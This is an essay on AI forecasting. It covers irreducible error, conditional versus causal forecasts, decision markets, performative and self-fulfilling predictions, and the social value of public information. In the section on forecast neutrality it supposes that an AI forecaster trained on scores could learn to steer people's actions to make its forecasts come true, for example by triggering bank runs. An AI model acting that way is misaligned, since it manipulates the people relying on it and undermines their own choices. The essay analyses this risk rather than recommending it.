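AI forecasters might now overtake humans by a wide margin, or they might stall. In a passage that Alexander quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think chance plays a large part in such events, so most of the remaining error is irreducible and trained humans are already close to the limit.

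The formula for the expected Brier score in the first section includes a term, p(1 − p), that remains even when a forecaster reports p honestly. If the chance of an event is 50%, that term is 0.25. But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with better information might be able to split a batch of 50% questions into two equal groups, one with an 80% chance and the other with a 20% chance, which would lower the expected score to 0.16. The dispute is over how much further anyone could split the questions using information that exists before the event.

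Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes evidence from a 2010 study of prediction markets in sport and film, co-written by Daniel Reeves. The markets' typical error in predicting sports results was only 3% smaller than that of a simple model based on home advantage and each team's win-loss record. For box-office takings, the markets had a 6% advantage over a model based on the number of screens and Google searches. If thousands of people betting money can hardly improve on such simple models, perhaps there is little more to learn that would make the forecasts better.

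Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, using salary caps and draft rules to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. But geopolitics seems easier to predict than sport. In the sports data, smart forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 on the Brier score, while on Metaculus the Pros beat it by 0.13.

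Alexander then makes three rough guesses about the best forecasts that any AI could achieve. He imagines an event that a market puts at 50% but that is going to happen, and estimates the average probability that an ideal forecaster would give it. His first estimate, 54%, assumes that AI will improve on humans by as much as the markets improved on Reeves's simple models. His second, 56%, uses the gap between ordinary professionals and Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team. The most optimistic, 62%, uses chess, in which computers kept improving long after they beat the world champion.

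So the best possible forecasters would move the market 4 to 12 points towards the truth. For calibrated forecasters, this would reduce the Brier score on such questions from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. Alexander admits these are rough calculations, and the chess comparison is especially loose, since a chess program can play itself millions of times and a forecaster can't replay history.

Even 4 points could be more useful than it sounds. A calibrated forecaster could average 54% by saying 50% on nine questions out of ten, and either 90% or 10% on the tenth. That forecaster would usually add nothing to the market but would occasionally give a minister decisive information.

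Alexander puts the chance that AIs will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. The results so far don't settle the question, because an AI that has just matched the best humans could go on to overtake them or stall. The bots' improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction therefore hasn't been disproved, though neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus contests test it exactly, because they mix geopolitical questions with ones about share prices and car sales.

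### Decades ahead and rare events

The Cup lasts four months, and researchers seldom want to wait much longer for their results. Alexander, again in Astral Codex Ten, knows of only one good study of forecasts over 25 years, and its forecasters were human. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. The 7% forecast for colds in 2040 therefore has much less behind it than a 7% forecast for next month. (There is also little evidence on questions about what would follow from a particular choice, which AI systems handled worse than ordinary ones in an earlier test.)

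Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to test, however far ahead they are made. Suppose a forecaster gives a pandemic a 1% chance each year when the true chance is 3%. Shulman estimates that COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion in damage, so she would understate the expected loss from a similar pandemic by more than $200 billion a year. Yet her expected Brier score would worsen by only 0.0004 (0.02²). The superforecasters' margin over the market on ForecastBench was more than forty times as large.

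Checking a forecaster's calibration wouldn't help much in finding out whether she underestimates rare disasters. If she gave a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent events that really had a 3% chance, there would be a 19% chance that no more than one of them happened, and her forecasts would look well calibrated. A forecaster can therefore reach the top of a leaderboard while being badly wrong about the risks that matter most to a government. Somebody also has to think of asking about a disaster beforehand, and no benchmark measures that.

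### Unprecedented change and AI progress

Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for what is new. Metaculus's reminder that the world changes slowly is good advice for most questions but may be bad advice for events with no close precedent.

Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and he decided that the question was too unusual for them. He admits this looks bad, because he rejected AI forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. But he had a reason besides wishful thinking, since AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

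According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In late November, the newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. A bot's win in the Cup was a milder surprise, since forecasters on Metaculus had given only a 15% chance that a bot would win.

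Some experts see no deep problem in these misses. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and because different AI abilities tend to advance together, several years of misses may reflect a single mistake. Others suspect that the usual method of reasoning from past rates fails in this field, and that people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, did better. Both explanations fit the fact that the misses were all too low, so we can't tell from that pattern whether the next forecast will be too low as well.

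This problem is not easy to correct. Alexander asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether one could tell an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly. They said that it just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without accounting for what fast progress would imply. The problem could also affect forecasts that seem unrelated to AI. How fast AI improves may partly determine whether the voter gets a recession or a boom over the next four years, so a forecaster that misjudges the speed could mislead her about both candidates.

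## Can a forecast tell people what their choice would cause?

An accurate forecast could also mislead Alexander's voter if it answered a slightly different question from the one she cares about. Suppose she asks, in 2025, whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the correct answer might be yes even if Democratic policies are good for the economy. Hard times under a Republican president help the Democrats win, and hard times often last, so a Democratic win would be a sign of a bad economy even if it didn't cause one.

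That answer is a conditional forecast. The voter needs a causal forecast, which would hold everything before the election fixed and change only who won.

### A stimulus that looks harmful

Suppose a government can pass a stimulus, which is extra spending meant to create jobs. Half of all years are recession years, and the government passes the stimulus in 80% of those and 20% of normal years. In recession years, unemployment is high 60% of the time with the stimulus and 80% of the time without it. In normal years, it is high 10% of the time with the stimulus and 20% without it. The table applies these made-up rates to 100 typical years.

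| | Years with the stimulus | High unemployment | Years without it | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 40 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Normal | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 50 | 16 |

The stimulus reduces unemployment both in recessions and in other years. It looks harmful in the conditional forecasts only because the government mostly uses it in recessions. Unemployment is high in 25 of the 50 years with the stimulus and 16 of the 50 without it, so the forecast chance of high unemployment is 50% with the stimulus and 32% without it.

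If the government passed the stimulus in all 100 years, unemployment would be high in 60% of the 50 recessions and 10% of the 50 normal years, or 35 years altogether. If it never passed the stimulus, unemployment would be high in 40 of the recessions and 10 of the normal years, or 50 years altogether. The causal forecast of high unemployment is therefore 50% without the stimulus and 35% with it, so the stimulus lowers the chance of high unemployment.

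Both forecasts for the stimulus are averages of the same two numbers, 60% and 10%. The conditional forecast weights them by how common recessions are in years with the stimulus (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%). The causal forecast weights them by how common recessions are in all years (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%).

Somebody who already knew that the country was in a recession would give the same answers to both questions, 60% with the stimulus and 80% without. The two kinds of forecast differ when something the forecaster doesn't know affects both the choice and the outcome. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder.

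Confounders can also hide an effect completely. If the government passed the stimulus in 64% of recessions and 36% of normal years, the forecast chance of high unemployment would be about 42% with or without the stimulus. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to one of the company's tools, two nearly identical forecasts mean that "the condition does not actually bear on the outcome". That conclusion would be wrong here, because the stimulus would still lower the chance of high unemployment by 15 percentage points. However, the guide directs people who have a choice to make to a separate tool for causal questions.

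In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's language models, how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced AI, and 8% if it didn't. A legislator who mistook these for causal forecasts would think a pause would make such an event almost eight times more likely.

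The model's explanation was quite different. According to the model, the law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and Congress would almost certainly need a great shock to change its mind. That shock would probably also involve the damage. This may be a sensible conditional forecast, but it doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote.

### What tournaments reward

Most tournament questions are about a single course of events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. A causal question compares two courses of events, only one of which will happen. Tournaments can score conditional questions by cancelling those whose condition doesn't occur, but forecasters can score better with answers that are less useful to a government.

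Suppose a tournament asks about unemployment with and without the stimulus. A forecaster who gives the conditional forecasts, 50% and 32%, can expect a Brier score of 0.234. One who gives the causal forecasts, 35% and 50%, can expect 0.261. She would do worse than someone who always said 50%, even though the government needs her numbers. Training an AI forecaster on questions like these would teach it to give conditional forecasts rather than causal ones.

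### Markets on policies that may never happen

Robin Hanson's proposal to let betting markets choose policies has the same weakness. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment is high, and traders get their money back if the government doesn't pass a stimulus. Traders can gain or lose only in years with the stimulus, so the contract's price of 50 cents reflects only those years. A matching contract for years without the stimulus is worth 32 cents. Anyone who takes the difference between these prices as the effect of the stimulus will reject it. More skilful traders wouldn't help, because the prices are already correct for what the contracts pay.

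If the government promised to follow the market, its own reasons for acting would matter less, but traders might then profit by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

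Traders earn money by improving the forecast for the option the company picks. If this trader honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company will pick wind, and she will earn nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company will pick solar, and she can expect a reward for her correction. Her lie leaves the company with a one-third chance of a profit instead of two fifths.

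Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with noticing this problem in 2010. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on market design, describes their result more broadly, noting that in some decision markets, even a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can gain by getting a worse option chosen.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honesty only if every option has some chance of selection. Otherwise traders have no reason to be accurate about options that nobody will try. In their scheme, the company chooses by lottery, but can give the best-looking option much higher odds than the rest. It then divides each trader's reward by the selected option's chance of being chosen. If an option with a 5% chance is selected, the reward is multiplied by twenty to make up for how rarely that happens.

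They compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If he tends to mark the same questions, students will neglect the rest. If he might mark any question, and gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to mark, students should work equally hard on all.

This would also correct the prices in the stimulus market. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, adapt the scheme to ordinary trading. Under their rules, traders would get no refunds, but a contract on high unemployment with the stimulus would pay $1 divided by the chance of the stimulus. If the government decided by lottery, with an 80% chance of passing the stimulus in a recession and a 20% chance in a normal year, the contract would pay $1.25 in a recession and $5 in a normal year.

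In a recession the contract would be worth 0.8 × 0.6 × $1.25 = 60 cents, and in a normal year 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 = 10 cents. Traders who didn't know which kind of year was coming would pay the average, 35 cents, which matches the causal forecast. The contract for high unemployment without the stimulus would cost 50 cents, which also matches.

The drawback is that the government must sometimes do what it believes is worse. A good forecaster was worth $6 million to the town deciding whether to build a flood barrier, but a 5% chance of taking the worse option would cost the town an average of $1.1 million per decision. The town could reduce that chance, but the payments would grow. If the chance were one in a thousand, a $1 contract would pay $1,000, so the market's sponsor would need large reserves and traders' earnings would depend heavily on luck.

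The political problem is probably bigger. A minister might have to withhold help during a recession because a random draw said to. She would be under great pressure to ignore the draw, and if traders expected her to give in, they would have no reason to forecast the unlikely option accurately. A lottery is also a terrible way to decide whether to go to war. It is easier to defend for small, repeated decisions, such as which towns should get a new job-training scheme first.

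Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert to recommend an option and paying her more if the result is good, which needs no lottery. For example, a consultant who received a share of the profits would recommend wind if she thought it had the better chance. But the company would have to define a good result beforehand, and it would get a recommendation without the odds behind it, whereas Alexander wanted his voter to see the odds and decide for herself what mattered.

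### How well AI answers conditional questions

An AI forecaster has no bets to protect, so people can ask it directly what their choice would cause. Alexander suggested this in his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, but acknowledged that there would be no sure way to grade the answer.

The little evidence on how AIs answer conditional questions is discouraging. In another Astral Codex Ten post from 2026, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on them about a year earlier. The AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. He gave no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AIs were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether AIs were better or worse than an average smart person.

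*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many ways of instructing language models to forecast. Only one set of instructions made the forecasts significantly less accurate. A superforecaster had written it around conditional odds ratios, which measure how much one event changes the odds of another. The study used older models, and bad instructions could also explain the result.

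FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by telling its AI to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast each option separately. Each forecast should include how other people would realistically react to the choice. For example, a public grant might attract other donors, and their money would count as an effect of the grant.

FutureSearch says a forecast can tell people what their choice would cause only when a specific person is deciding and supplies the relevant background, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. These conditions leave less room for confounders. If a decision is months away, for instance, the AI's forecast also reflects what would have to happen first, as Claude's did with the pause law.

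A philanthropist awarding a grant usually meets all four conditions, but a parliament debating a stimulus doesn't, because hundreds of people vote, the debate can take months and a later parliament can repeal the law. FutureSearch says it hasn't solved its own pause-law example. Its method may therefore be more useful for private choices than for the collective decisions that Shulman and Forethought hope to improve. FutureSearch, which sells the product, believes its AI advises as well as a great human forecaster, but it bases this on reading the AI's reasoning.

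### Building a causal forecast from conditional ones

The experts Alexander interviewed also suggested combining many conditional forecasts. In the stimulus example, you ask the AI about unemployment with and without a stimulus, both if there is a recession and if there isn't. You then average the answers for each policy, weighting them by the overall chance of a recession.

Real policies have many possible confounders. Ten yes-or-no variables would make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but would add only somewhat to the cost of using an AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

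The method depends on choosing the right variables. Leaving out recessions would give the misleading 50% and 32% again, and including the wrong variable can also distort the result. Suppose the stimulus creates jobs by getting people to spend more in shops. Comparing only years in which shops were equally busy after the decision would remove the benefit you were trying to measure. The variables should therefore describe the world before the choice. Many combinations of their values will also be so rare that the AI has hardly any past cases to learn from.

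### Replaying history in Freeciv

Researchers can change a choice in a computer game and rerun it, which they can't do with the stimulus in a real recession. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute built on Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series in which rival nations found cities, develop technologies and fight each other. A language model reads a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts what will happen later, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.

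For a causal question, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and let the computer play on. They tried turning a nation into a republic and, separately, giving it 500 gold, more than any nation had in the paper's sample report. They could then check forecasts for the changed game against what happened in it.

Telling the models about the change improved the forecasts of all nine main models for both changes, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062. A separate trial with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a dummy condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 when the nation became a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. These results can be compatible, because a model might benefit from hearing about a change and still forecast the changed game badly.

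Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, not a full test. The models were ordinary language models from 2025 with no web search, so the specialised forecasters of late 2026 might do better. There is also no useful human comparison yet. In a pilot on ordinary questions about the game, ten people's combined forecasts were no better than assigning each possible answer equal probability.

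Alexander thinks Freeciv could still provide useful preliminary evidence. The real world is harder to forecast, but AIs may lose about as much accuracy in both settings moving from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. One reason for doubt is that the researchers make their changes by editing a file, whereas parliaments pass a stimulus for reasons, and a forecaster has to avoid treating those reasons as effects of the policy. To test whether forecasters can do this, the institute could compare the edited games with games in which nations became republics on their own. Lee and colleagues explain how to collect such games, but their first release doesn't include them.

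### Trusting a forecast that nobody can score

Two AI forecasters could have identical records and still give a government opposite advice about a stimulus. Both might give high unemployment a 50% chance in years with the stimulus and 32% in years without it. In one forecaster's causal model, recessions explain the difference and the stimulus helps. In the other's, the stimulus destroys jobs. They would always get the same score on questions like these, however many years a forecasting tournament ran, because their forecasts would be the same.

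More detailed questions could tell them apart. If the tournament also asked about unemployment during recessions, the forecaster who blamed the stimulus would make worse predictions. So a good record can justify trusting parts of a causal forecast, such as the chance of a recession and what usually happens in one, but it can't show that the forecaster has thought of every important confounder.

Skill on one kind of ordinary question also doesn't guarantee skill on another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news made their forecasts more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours. Their skill probably wouldn't carry over fully to causal questions either.

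Randomised trials offer a more direct test. If officials choose by lottery who gets a place on a job-training scheme, the difference in outcomes between the people who got a place and those who didn't measures what the scheme caused, give or take some chance variation. An AI could forecast that difference before the results came out, and we could then score its forecast against them. A long record of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to trust the AI about similar schemes, but a weaker reason to trust it about a national stimulus, which a government can't give to a random half of the economy.

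Human advisers have the same problem. Nobody can score an economist's claim about what would have happened without a stimulus, but ministers still have to decide. An AI's causal forecast probably deserves about as much trust as a well-informed adviser's argument, so people should judge it mainly by its reasons, which are often available. For example, Claude's explanation showed that its 62% was not an estimate of what a pause would cause.

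## What happens to a forecast when everyone acts on it?

Publishing a forecast can change what happens, a possibility that Good's proof about free information leaves out. Many people see the forecast and react to it and to each other. Their belief in it may make it true or false, and sometimes even a correct forecast leaves all of them worse off.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose 900 drivers would take a certain road if nobody published a traffic forecast. For every two cars in a published forecast, one of these drivers goes another way, so a forecast of P cars leaves 900 − P/2 on the road. If the forecaster publishes 900, only 450 cars arrive. If the forecaster publishes 450 the next day, 675 arrive. Only a forecast of 600 comes true, since 900 − 300 = 600. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called self-consistent.

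If an outcome has upper and lower limits and never jumps as the forecast changes, there is a forecast that will come true even after people react to it. Two papers from 1954 proved this using a theorem from topology. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can change how people vote, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Their results showed that the economist Oskar Morgenstern had been too pessimistic in 1928, when he argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people's reactions could falsify them.

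For a single road, the proof is simple. A forecast of no cars can't be too high, and a forecast of as many cars as the road can hold can't be too low. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in traffic, at least one forecast in that range must be exactly right.

Finding that number is harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in the 1954 papers has to know how far people will believe her. If half the drivers who would have changed route ignore the forecast, the number of cars is 900 − P/4, and the self-consistent forecast is 720. A forecast of 600 would bring 750 cars. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy and finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of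 data.

A forecaster can also learn from people's reactions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper studies what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data affected by its earlier predictions, and gives the conditions under which the model settles on predictions that fit the outcomes they produce.

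In the road example, a forecaster who publishes the previous day's count will approach the self-consistent forecast, because her error halves every day. Suppose instead that drivers react three times as strongly, so that 1,500 − 1.5P cars come when the forecast is P. The self-consistent forecast is still 600, but if she starts at 620, her next forecasts are 570, 645 and about 533, and the error keeps growing. She would do better to publish the average of all the counts so far, which takes her from 620 to 570, 608 and 601. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms will settle in this way, and gives traffic prediction as one use.

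### When the most accurate forecast isn't the most useful

People's reactions to a forecast do sometimes change abruptly at a threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of graduating, and that 70% of a group of similar students graduate with help and 40% without it. Any forecast below 50% turns out too low because the students get help, and any forecast of 50% or more turns out too high because they don't.

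Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get around this by randomising. For example, the forecaster could give a randomly chosen third of the students a forecast of 49.9% and the rest 50%. Half of all the students would graduate, so forecasts of about 50% would be right on average. The error would show up only in a check that separated the 49.9% forecasts from the 50% ones.

But two thirds of the students would go without help. A forecaster who said 40% for every student would get them all help, and 70% would graduate. Her average Brier score would be 0.30, worse than the randomising forecaster's 0.25, so she would rank lower on a leaderboard even though her forecasts were more useful.

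The same thing can happen with disasters. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a forecast of a disease's spread that looks wrong because governments acted on it. If a forecaster gives an epidemic a 90% chance and her warning prevents it, she scores 0.81, far worse than if she had said 50%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to bring about a particular outcome. Doctors and health ministers usually care more about the outcome.

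### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Drivers avoid a road they expect others to take, but bank depositors want to withdraw their money if they expect others to withdraw theirs, because a bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used bank runs to illustrate the self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose a bank's depositors all trust the same AI forecaster, and the bank will fail if more than 30% of them withdraw in the same week. If the AI gives the bank a 2% chance of failing, hardly anyone withdraws, and banks given that forecast fail about 2% of the time. If it gives a 98% chance, many depositors rush to withdraw, and banks given that forecast fail about 98% of the time. Both forecasts are well calibrated and would get the same average Brier score, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, even though its choice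 will probably decide whether the bank survives.

But a bank whose loans are worthless will probably fail whatever anyone publishes, and a reassuring forecast would be false. The forecaster has a choice only when the bank is sound enough to survive if people trust it.

Palacio-Vera's model suggests that these cases also differ in whether people must fully believe the forecast. If drivers partly correct their expectations after each mistake, traffic eventually settles at the same level whether or not they fully believe the forecast. With depositors, the outcome depends on what they believe, so a public forecast comes true only if they fully believe it. A forecaster who knew depositors would only half believe her could privately predict the result correctly while publishing a number she knew was wrong.

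### Whether a forecast can be neutral

Alexander wanted an AI that would describe the consequences of each option and leave the choice to the voter. For most questions, this is nearly neutral. Forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it falls, and a forecast of Tesla's deliveries probably has little effect on them. But a forecaster who picks one of two self-consistent forecasts for a bank has influenced the outcome, even if she recommends nothing and says nothing false. If she refuses to answer, depositors may take that as a bad sign.

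The Brier score doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. The proof that it rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability. Perdomo gives an example in which it does. If the forecaster says 50% or less, the true chance is one percentage point higher than her forecast, and if she says more than 50%, it is one point lower. Forecasts that alternate between 50% and slightly more are almost perfectly calibrated, but they score about 0.25, the worst result available in this example. If she says 0%, the event happens only 1% of the time, and she scores 0.01. She scores just as well by saying 100%, because both forecasts make the outcome more predictable.

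Developers who train an AI forecaster to get good scores could unintentionally train it to steer people. This can happen only if the training includes the effects of the system's own forecasts, which training on past events and small tournaments mostly doesn't. The risk is more serious once many people use the system and its developers retrain it on the results.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a measure called performative power, which is how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A blogger with 200 readers can't start a bank run by predicting one, but an AI that most depositors consult might. AI forecasts can improve collective decisions only if people use them, but as more people do, the forecasts become less neutral because they have more influence on the outcome.

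The forecaster could adopt a public rule, such as always choosing the self-consistent forecast that is better for depositors. That would make sense for banks because almost everyone wants a sound bank to survive. Choosing a rule for elections would be much harder. If donors desert any candidate forecast to lose badly, either "she will lose badly" or "it will be close" might come true, depending on which was published, and no rule for choosing between them would look neutral to both parties.

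### Early news and lost insurance

A forecast can also do harm even when it doesn't affect the event it predicts. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that people may be willing to pay to keep a perfect forecast secret.

Suppose one farmer will harvest 150 tonnes of grain in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, while her neighbour will harvest the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each is sure of 100 tonnes. But if a perfect weather forecast comes out before they have agreed, whoever expects the good harvest will refuse to share. The total is still 200 tonnes, but each farmer now has an even chance of 150 or 50 instead of a certain 100. If each farmer values a harvest in proportion to its square root, that gamble is worth the same as a certain 93.3 tonnes, so before the forecast came out, each would have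 given up as much as 6.7 tonnes to suppress it.

Homeowners face the same problem. If an AI could tell everyone which houses were going to flood over the next ten years, the owners of those houses couldn't get affordable flood insurance, and nobody else would want any.

Hirshleifer points out that the forecast does no harm if the farmers have already signed their agreement, and that the result assumes they can't use the forecast to produce more. If they used it to choose a crop that does better in wet years, the larger harvest might outweigh the lost insurance. Similarly, a flood forecast is more valuable to a town that can still build a barrier than to one that can only argue over who pays for the damage. Long insurance contracts would also help if people signed them before the forecasts improved and the insurer couldn't cancel them.

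### When people rely too much on a public forecast

Suppose thousands of fund managers are estimating what a company is worth. Each has done her own research, and all have seen the same public forecast. Each wants to be right, but also gains by being closer to the others' estimates than her rivals are. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show that even rational managers will then give the public forecast too much weight, because it helps them predict the others' estimates as well as the company's value.

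In their model, the precision of a piece of information is 1 divided by its average squared error. The public forecast has precision α, each manager's research has precision β, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much each manager cares about matching the others. Managers' estimates would be most accurate if they gave the public forecast a weight of α/(α + β), but they give it α/(α + (1 − r)β), which is larger. Because one manager's gain from matching the others is another's loss, the group as a whole benefits only from accuracy.

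For example, suppose r is 3/4, and the average squared error is 0.125 for each manager's research and 1 for the public forecast. Managers would minimize the average squared error of their estimates by giving the forecast a weight of 1/9, but they give it 1/3. Their error is then 0.167, compared with 0.111 at the best weight and 0.125 if nobody had published a forecast.

This example is close to the worst case, as Svensson (2006) showed in a published comment, *Social Value of Public Information*. (The comment and the reply to it both reuse the original paper's title.) In the same model, making the public forecast more precise does harm only if r is more than 1/2 and α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r) times β. That multiple is never more than one eighth, so harm is possible only when the public forecast is less than one eighth as precise as the managers' own research. If the two were equally precise,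 the average squared error in the example would fall to 0.085. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank's information would be eight times as noisy as a private investor's.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted his conclusions but added two reservations. If people care almost entirely about matching each other, a public forecast is better than none only if it is nearly as precise as their own information. And if the forecaster shares a mistaken conventional wisdom with everyone else, a forecast that is more accurate on average can still do more harm. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the original warning is much stronger when a central bank acts on the economy as well as making announcements.

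Svensson's reply seems the better guide for most AI forecasts. If these forecasts are about as accurate as the best human forecasts, few people will have private information eight times as precise. The exceptions are likely to be local. Someone who has watched the same river for forty years may know much more about it than an AI, and the town would be worse off if she kept quiet because everyone else was quoting the AI.

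Morris and colleagues also worried that if a central bank shapes traders' beliefs too well, it will find only its own views when it looks to the market for information. An AI forecaster that uses betting prices could have the same problem if the bettors had consulted it first.

### Forecasts between rivals

Some people who react to a forecast are trying to defeat each other. Suppose two countries both claim a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. (All the numbers about war here and below are invented.) If each country thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 by fighting. No division of the territory can give them both 60, so they may well go to war.

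Now suppose they both trust an AI that gives the first country a 60% chance of winning and the second 40%. The first expects to gain 50 from a war and the second 30. Any division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Forethought thinks trusted AI forecasts could help in negotiations like this.

The same AI could also cause a war. If it privately tells the first country that its rival's air defences will be down next month, and that an attack would have a 90% chance of success, the first country expects to gain 80 by attacking. The second country still thinks its own chance of winning is 40%, so it will offer no more than 70.

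Even a forecast that both sides see can be dangerous. Suppose it shows the first country's chance of winning a war falling from 60% to 30% over five years as its rival rearms. The rival could offer a generous settlement today, but it would have good reason to reopen it later, when the first country could expect to gain less by fighting. The first country may therefore attack while its chances are still good. More accurate forecasts would prevent wars that start from a mistake about who is stronger, but not wars that start because neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain.

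Accurate forecasts can also keep rivals in a bad situation. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeatedly choose their best response to a calibrated public forecast. Over time, their behaviour converges to a mixture of Nash equilibria, situations in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. An arms race can be one such equilibrium. Two countries might both prefer to disarm together, but if each correctly expects the other to arm, each will arm too.

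Private forecasts can be just as wasteful among traders, though their rivalry is milder. In Hirshleifer's example, someone who secretly learns that next year's harvest will be good can increase his share from 200 units of corn to 333 by trading with people who don't know, and they lose what he gains. If everybody had learned the news, they would all have kept their 200. People may therefore spend a lot on forecasts that don't benefit society as a whole. Cheap AI makes each forecast less wasteful, but it won't stop traders from paying for one that is slightly better or faster than everyone else's.

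### What a forecaster can do about it

The simplest remedy is to predict how people will respond to the published forecast and publish the self-consistent number, as with the 600 cars. This works best for things that happen often, because the forecaster can see how people reacted last time. For a rare event such as a banking panic, she has little to learn from. She has to predict what each possible announcement would cause, and she can never check her predictions for the ones she didn't make. Even if she could predict all these effects perfectly, she would still have two self-consistent forecasts for the bank.

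She could instead publish several scenarios. For the road, she might say that 900 cars will come if nobody changes route and 600 if drivers react as usual. For the epidemic, she might give a 90% chance if the government does nothing and 10% if it closes schools, so that her forecast isn't counted as a mistake if the warning works. For the bank, she could say that it will survive unless more than 30% of depositors withdraw in the same week. This is true whatever the depositors do, and the regulator can use it to work out how much emergency cash the bank might need.

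But the depositors want to know whether the others will withdraw, and they can't learn that from the scenarios. Some will take the mention of failure as a warning. Another forecaster may put a probability on each scenario, and then everyone will react to those probabilities.

Withholding or delaying a forecast sometimes helps. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began publishing its trade figures quarterly instead of monthly because errors in the monthly figures were moving financial markets too much. A statistics office can do this because it controls the figures. If anyone can get an AI forecast about a bank for a few dollars, there may be no single publisher who can delay it.

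Changing the situation probably works better against bank runs than changing the forecast. If the government credibly guarantees deposits, depositors have little reason to run, and a forecast that a bank will fail no longer causes it to fail. Road tolls or early insurance contracts can sometimes give drivers and farmers similar protection. Rival countries have no government above them to guarantee a settlement, so a forecaster can do much less in their case.

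## Would voters and governments act on better forecasts?

A forecast can start or prevent a bank run only if people believe it and have a decision it could change. The argument for AI forecasting assumes that people will use forecasts to make decisions. The evidence for this is better for individuals than for governments.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

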